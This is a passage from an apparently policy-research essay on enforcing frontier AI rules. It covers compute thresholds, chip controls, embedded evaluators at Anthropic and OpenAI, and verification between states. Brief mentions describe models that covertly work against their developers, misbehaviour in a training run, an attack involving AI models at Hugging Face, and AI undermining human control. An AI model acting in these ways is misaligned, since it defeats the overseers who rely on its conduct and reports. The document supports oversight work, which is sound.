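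The best case for the influence of reputation comes from research on privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies. Bamberger and Mulligan agree with critics that US privacy law is weak and confusing on paper, but they found that the Federal Trade Commission, campaigners, the press and a growing privacy profession had pushed companies to do more than the law required. In their later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, they found the strongest corporate privacy management in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to concentrate on compliance procedures. If this is right, clearer legal text can sometimes lead companies to do less.

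The American interviews were with officers whom their peers considered leaders, so they provide little evidence about ordinary companies. They also cover how companies manage privacy rather than what happens to people's data. The FTC is an enforcer, so this account is still partly about enforcement capacity.

*Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It reviews 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law, none of which found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. In one survey of popular European websites, 92% tracked visitors before giving any notice. Lancieri blames companies' information advantage, their market power and the underfunding of regulators. The information advantage is the least convincing explanation for website tracking, because researchers can detect tracking from outside and the owners of popular sites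 are easy to find. Regulators' lack of staff or will is a better explanation. The two accounts are compatible if leading companies run good privacy programmes while most websites do not.

In the eight cases, reputation worked best when a well-known company had made a specific promise and someone with a stake in it could check whether it was kept, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers. Legitimacy is harder to judge because none of the cases includes a good survey of whether developers think the rules are right, though some programmers appear to respect copyleft licences out of conviction.

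Political will alone decided several outcomes. BIS chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Fortune (2025) describes the reversal on the H20 as part of a trade truce with China. Neither decision had much to do with whether BIS could catch violators. Political will also determines future capacity, since politicians set budgets. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, doubts that governments with budget problems will pay for AI regulators. Governments with healthier budgets are investing in AI companies, "and you don't want to enforce against that", he says in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*.

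Legal text is the limit that most clearly ended cases outright. Ziff Davis lost its robots.txt claim over the meaning of "controls access", Getty could not sue in London over training that took place elsewhere, and California officials concluded that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. In each case the facts were known or the judge assumed them, so a larger enforcement budget would not have changed the outcome.

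### Where text and capacity overlap

Some of the most useful enforcement powers come from statutes. *Regulatory Enforcement*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes the Brookings researcher Alex Engler on the "critical capacity" that agencies lack for overseeing algorithms, which includes the authority to make companies retain data. Without that authority, an agency may have excellent investigators but no data for them to examine. Danish employers' wage reports, discovery in American lawsuits and incident reports in California also depend on a legal duty.

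New York's hiring law does not make employers declare exempt tools, so outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who break the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, which hiring more people to read websites would not solve.

Governments can also adopt rules before they are able to enforce them. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical AI governance, gives examples from the EU, the United States and China of rules whose enforcement needs tools and methods that researchers have yet to develop. A legislature can require a developer to test for a dangerous ability, but the requirement achieves little until someone has a reliable test.

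Some cases need both enforcement capacity and legal text. Chips that report their location, for example, require working technology and a law that makes smugglers' suppliers install it. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask what share of the failure is due to each.

### How much enforcement capacity explains

No study measures compliance in the same way across these fields, so the evidence supports a ranking but no percentages.

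Access to evidence probably explains the most. It is the weakest step in six cases, and the Danish tax experiment, the best-designed study of the question, supports the same conclusion. Legal text is a close second. It produced the fastest change, in Nvidia's H20 sales, and the largest payment, in the Anthropic settlement. It ranks lower because in those cases it worked only on companies that an enforcer could see and reach. A fair objection is that access to evidence is often itself a product of the law.

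The ability to reach a violator and its assets matters in fewer cases, but when it is missing, little else can make up for it, as Clearview's unpaid fines show. Reputation ranks below these three because it has mainly restrained a few famous companies, and only where they had made voluntary promises. Political will is the hardest to rank and could belong much higher, because an investigation that officials quietly decide not to open leaves no trace.

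The number of inspectors and their budgets, which people often mean by enforcement capacity, have the least direct support as limits on AI rules. The New York audit is the main evidence for them, and it also points to unused resources. Larger staffs might well matter for export checks or at the EU's AI Office, but nobody has compared results before and after an increase. The cases therefore best support a narrower hypothesis, that evidence and reach limit AI rules more than staffing does.

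*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) places technologies on a spectrum of detectability, with nuclear weapons the easiest to detect, biological weapons in the middle and AI the hardest. Satellites can detect enrichment plants, whereas training a model on rented computers looks from outside like forecasting the weather. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders but doubts that they can restrain its development worldwide.

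The spectrum seems right for a small model but too pessimistic for the largest ones, which need thousands of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s. The paper acknowledges that this number comes from a single analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study. It also acknowledges that it does not specify what should happen after detection, and the Clearview case suggests that this gap matters.

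Koonin also argues that supervision works for banks because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights. But a developer that leaves the EU to escape EU regulators gives up its European customers, so large developers are less mobile than Koonin suggests.

### What the counts leave out

Counts of violations leave out those that nobody detects, and estimates of how many are missing are guesses. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired for training AI in 2024, so smuggling could have been anything from a nuisance to a major source of supply. The ranking above has the same weakness because it also relies on detected cases.

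More enforcement can also make a problem look worse. Suppose companies commit 1,000 violations a year and an agency finds 10% of them, or 100. The agency then hires more investigators, which deters 200 violations and raises the detection rate to 25%. It now finds 200 of the remaining 800. Its published total has doubled, even though violations have fallen by a fifth. The rise in BIS indictments in 2025 could reflect more smuggling, better detection or both.

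Researchers and journalists are more drawn to spectacular failures than to routine compliance. A $2.5 billion smuggling scheme involving a hair dryer gets more attention than an exporter who filled in the forms correctly. Official activity is uneven too. The newsletter techieray's regulation tracker has more than 1,825 entries on privacy and cybersecurity and about 240 on copyright. Those numbers show where governments are busy, but they don't show which rules companies break most often.

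The cases also use different units. Compliance with robots.txt is measured as a share of page requests, while chip smuggling is estimated as a quantity of hardware, with no agreed denominator. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* contrasts this with banking, where the Basel Accords turn the goal of safe banks into numbers that auditors can check. It suggests tracking measures such as how quickly regulators investigate and whether they have adequate staff. Such figures would make regulators easier to compare, but they measure effort, and a busy agency can still miss most violations.

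Some successes leave no record either. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools because of the law, even without enforcement. An employer that dropped its tool publishes no audit, so in a survey of websites it looks the same as one that kept its tool and ignored the law.

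## How frontier AI rules can be made enforceable

The eight cases suggest testing any proposed AI rule by asking who, apart from the violator, will know when someone breaks it. If nobody will, a higher fine or a larger agency achieves little. Legislators can often fix this by putting the duty on a different company or by requiring someone else to keep records.

### Duties on suppliers and hosts

A frontier developer depends on a chip designer, a server manufacturer and often a cloud company. A site that shares models needs a payment firm to earn money. These suppliers can refuse a customer without proving anything in court. Civitai banned models of real people within days of losing its card processor, and Nvidia stopped selling the H20 to China once the US government required a licence.

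Duties at a chokepoint can harm lawful customers, because a supplier may drop them on mere suspicion. Violators may also find another supplier, as Civitai's users did when they moved thousands of banned models to Hugging Face. These duties therefore work best where replacing the supplier takes years, which is true of advanced chips and much less true of web hosting.

Cloud companies could also tell regulators who is training large models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden had already ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

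Identity checks can fail. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. International standards call for such firms to identify their clients, yet nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. A regulator could cheaply test cloud companies' identity checks in the same way.

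Cloud reports would also miss developers such as Google, Meta and xAI when they train in their own data centres. Nvidia's delivery records could cover many of the chips Meta and xAI use. Google designs its own chips, so the best outside records would come from the companies that manufacture them and from Google's electricity suppliers.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Lawmakers have mostly used the number of training operations to decide which models a rule covers. For an ordinary language model, this is roughly

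operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶. Where a developer keeps these numbers secret, its bills for computing time give a regulator another way to check.

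A fixed threshold becomes outdated because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below California's threshold. Developers can also make a small model more capable without crossing the threshold, by training it on a larger model's outputs or letting it compute for longer before answering. Meanwhile, budgets are growing, so more unremarkable models cross the threshold.

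Capability thresholds track danger more directly but are harder to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated in its public risk report that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in a confidential version that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a legal duty had started at a factor of two, lawyers could have disputed the 1.97 figure for years.

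Training computation is therefore the better trigger for a duty to report, since developers have to budget for it in advance. A regulator could lower the threshold each year, although companies would lobby over every revision. Capability tests could then determine which models need stricter safeguards.

### Witnesses, lawsuits and money

Employers' reports keep Danish wage earners honest about their income, and cloud companies could supply similar records of computing use. But only a developer's own staff know whether it ran the safety tests it promised. Rewards may encourage them to report violations. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies were discovered. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health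 care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine is limited by the size of the fine. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 at 30%, the top rate in the proposed scheme for chip smuggling. That is not much for an engineer who may never work in the industry again. A fixed reward from a public fund would solve this, but the agency would need staff to sort through weak claims.

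Private lawsuits worked in the Anthropic book case because each owner could claim damages. They work less well for catastrophic risk, since a skipped safety test has no obvious victim until something goes wrong. A legislature could instead let any resident sue for a court order requiring a missing report. The resident could recover legal fees but not damages, which would discourage speculative suits. This approach would help only with violations that outsiders can see.

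Compulsory insurance would help pay for a disaster when the company responsible could not. US nuclear operators must buy private cover and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide more than $10 billion. Insurers also have a reason to inspect the companies they cover, because their own money is at stake. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none from AI catastrophes, so the first premiums would be close to guesses. Requiring cover only for very large training runs would avoid shutting out small developers.

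The AI cases offered little direct evidence on whether more staff would help, but banking provides a better test. In 1983 a regional office that supervised American savings and loan associations moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left instead of moving. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, even though the same law applied to both. This makes staffing look more important than it did from the AI cases alone.

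A levy on developers could pay for enforcement staff. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million a year, enough to employ 80 people at $250,000 each. That is slightly more than the 71 people in the AI Office's compliance and advanced-model units. A levy protects an agency from budget cuts, but officials may hesitate to upset the companies that fund them.

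### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a finished model can miss what went wrong during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

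On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under earlier terms, Anthropic had the right to block their review entirely, though it neither did so nor redacted anything.

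Under the new terms, METR reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, the company refused to hand over the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

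OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four evaluators on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of all four.

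| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training data | Two reports; employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Model versions and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
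| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse the models' internal workings | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's staff |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The ban on publishing about internal models is a serious limit because at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will depend on that committee to act on any findings the public cannot read.

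Transluce itself says this is not "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

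The obvious weakness of both programmes is that the companies can end them. Gyges (2026) also argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make evaluators more independent. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but a regulator could adopt them all for AI.

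Even an independent evaluator needs a way to assess risk, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for judging whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Redactions make this worse because other researchers cannot learn from evidence they cannot see.

### The record of resident bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. These supervisors have a legal right to see records, and their agencies can order changes and impose fines, but the law keeps most of their findings secret. METR can publish its conclusions but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

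Examiners have often found problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough. At Wells Fargo, federal examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices, but regulators did not fine the bank for opening fake accounts until 2016.

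How strict examiners are also depends on whom they work for. State and federal examiners take turns at many American banks and apply the same rules, but Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. An AI law could counter such leniency by requiring the regulator to publish any serious warning that a developer has not resolved within, say, 90 days. However, developers might then argue over every warning instead of fixing the problem.

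### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

At the end of November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes its five parts:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block training as well as release.
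- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A developer would have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one.
- Models above certain capability levels could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

Amodei opposes a general pause and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

Evaluators embedded in a company could check its computing logs to see which model its researchers are using, which would make the waiting period much easier to enforce. Without this access, outsiders would have to trust the company. The rule would still need tighter wording, because a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements and calling none of them "significant".

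Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them. Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate.

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay, arguing that a company winning the AI race should not set the pace.

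The charge has some force, because testing and licensing cost a rich company relatively little and a waiting period that binds everyone could preserve the leader's advantage. But the law would exempt companies far from the frontier, and Anthropic would itself have to wait while foreign competitors might not. Its motives matter less than who would choose the evaluators and set the thresholds. If an independent regulator did both, the law could restrain Anthropic whatever the company hoped to gain. Lack of political will is another obstacle. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

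### Checking limits between states

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, neither could fine the other, and each would want proof that the other was complying but would not want to reveal its own models. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts to check that the results matched the fingerprints.

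If 1% of a data centre's work broke the agreement, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But these checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inspections | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Power use and satellite images | Where large data centres are | Whether they are training a model or serving users |
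| Chip records and repeated calculations | Whether declared work was what the developer said | Work on undeclared chips |

A rough calculation suggests that a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would need a large site. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice, so the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 290 days on 10,000 H100s. A site with that many chips would draw around 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes, and one analysis suggests that outsiders can detect a site of that size.

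Algorithmic progress reduces the amount of computing power that enforcers must be able to detect. After two more years at Epoch's rate, a developer could train an equally capable model in 290 days on 1,250 chips. Uncounted chips are already a problem. Epoch's low estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days if all the chips worked together. An agreement would therefore need a far more accurate count of chips than anyone has now.

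Developers could also split a run between smaller sites, so inspectors cannot assume that a large run needs one large building. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method that let separate groups of chips train one model with 500 times less communication. The following year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than 10²⁶, so it does not show that anyone could hide a frontier run this way.

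The two governments have so far taken a much smaller step. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either country to let inspectors in.

### Rewriting a rule step by step

Suppose a legislature requires developers to complete an adequate risk assessment before any large training run. Enforcement of this rule could fail at every step between a violation and a penalty.

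| Step | Where the rule fails | How to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Nobody outside knows that a run has started | The developer notifies the regulator 30 days before a run above 10²⁶ operations; cloud companies and chip sellers separately report large customers |
| Someone identifies the violator | A company splits the run among subsidiaries | The threshold counts all linked companies and data centres together |
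| An enforcer has jurisdiction | The developer is abroad | The duty applies to anyone who sells the model or rents chips in the country |
| The enforcer proves the case | Nobody can agree on what "adequate" means | The law lists the required tests and makes the developer keep its records for five years |
| An agency imposes a sanction | A small fine is cheaper than waiting, or officials do nothing | The fine is up to 2% of revenue, and the regulator must publish a decision by a deadline |
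| Someone collects it | The company running the training has no assets | The parent company is liable, or the developer posts a bond |

The notice should include a hash of the assessment, so that an inspector could detect any later edit. The developer could then keep the text confidential until the inspector asks for it, but could not write it after the run and backdate it.

The expected penalty under SB 53's maximum fine is $30,000, given the 3% chance of punishment in the earlier example of a hidden violation. The rewrite raises the maximum to $400 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. Even a 10% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $40 million, more than the $30 million the developer in the earlier example gained by releasing its model early.

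The new rule still cannot guarantee a good assessment. A company could run every listed test but interpret the results too optimistically, and an evaluator might not be able to prove it wrong. The regulator should also be able to lower the threshold, because algorithmic progress would otherwise let developers legally avoid the rule.

### Costs and objections

Identity checks and computing reports are a form of surveillance. Cloud companies hold the data of hospitals, newspapers and political campaigns, and a government could misuse the power to find out who their customers are. A high reporting threshold limits this risk. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour, so very few customers would appear in the reports. Regulators would also need only the customer's name and the amount of computing used, not the customer's data.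 The risk would grow if regulators repeatedly lowered the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress.

The same calculation eases much of the worry about small firms, since a company that can spend $140 million on one training run can afford a risk assessment. Suppliers are more of a concern, because a small cloud company might find it cheaper to turn away foreign customers than to check them.

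Inspectors may also leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR discusses its most sensitive work only under code names and among the researchers directly involved. These precautions reduce the risk, but every new evaluator gives attackers another target. A law could give a regulator the full evidence and the public a redacted version. That would have avoided the impasse over METR's report, in which even a parliamentary committee could not see the evidence.

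Some rules may be worth having even if nobody enforces them. The economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell in Swiss cantons that abolished compulsory voting, even though the fine for not voting had been only symbolic. People can learn from a rule what others expect of them, and an engineer who objects to skipping a safety test is in a stronger position if the law requires the test. But voters lose little by going to the polls, whereas a developer that obeys an unenforced rule may fall weeks behind a competitor that ignores it.
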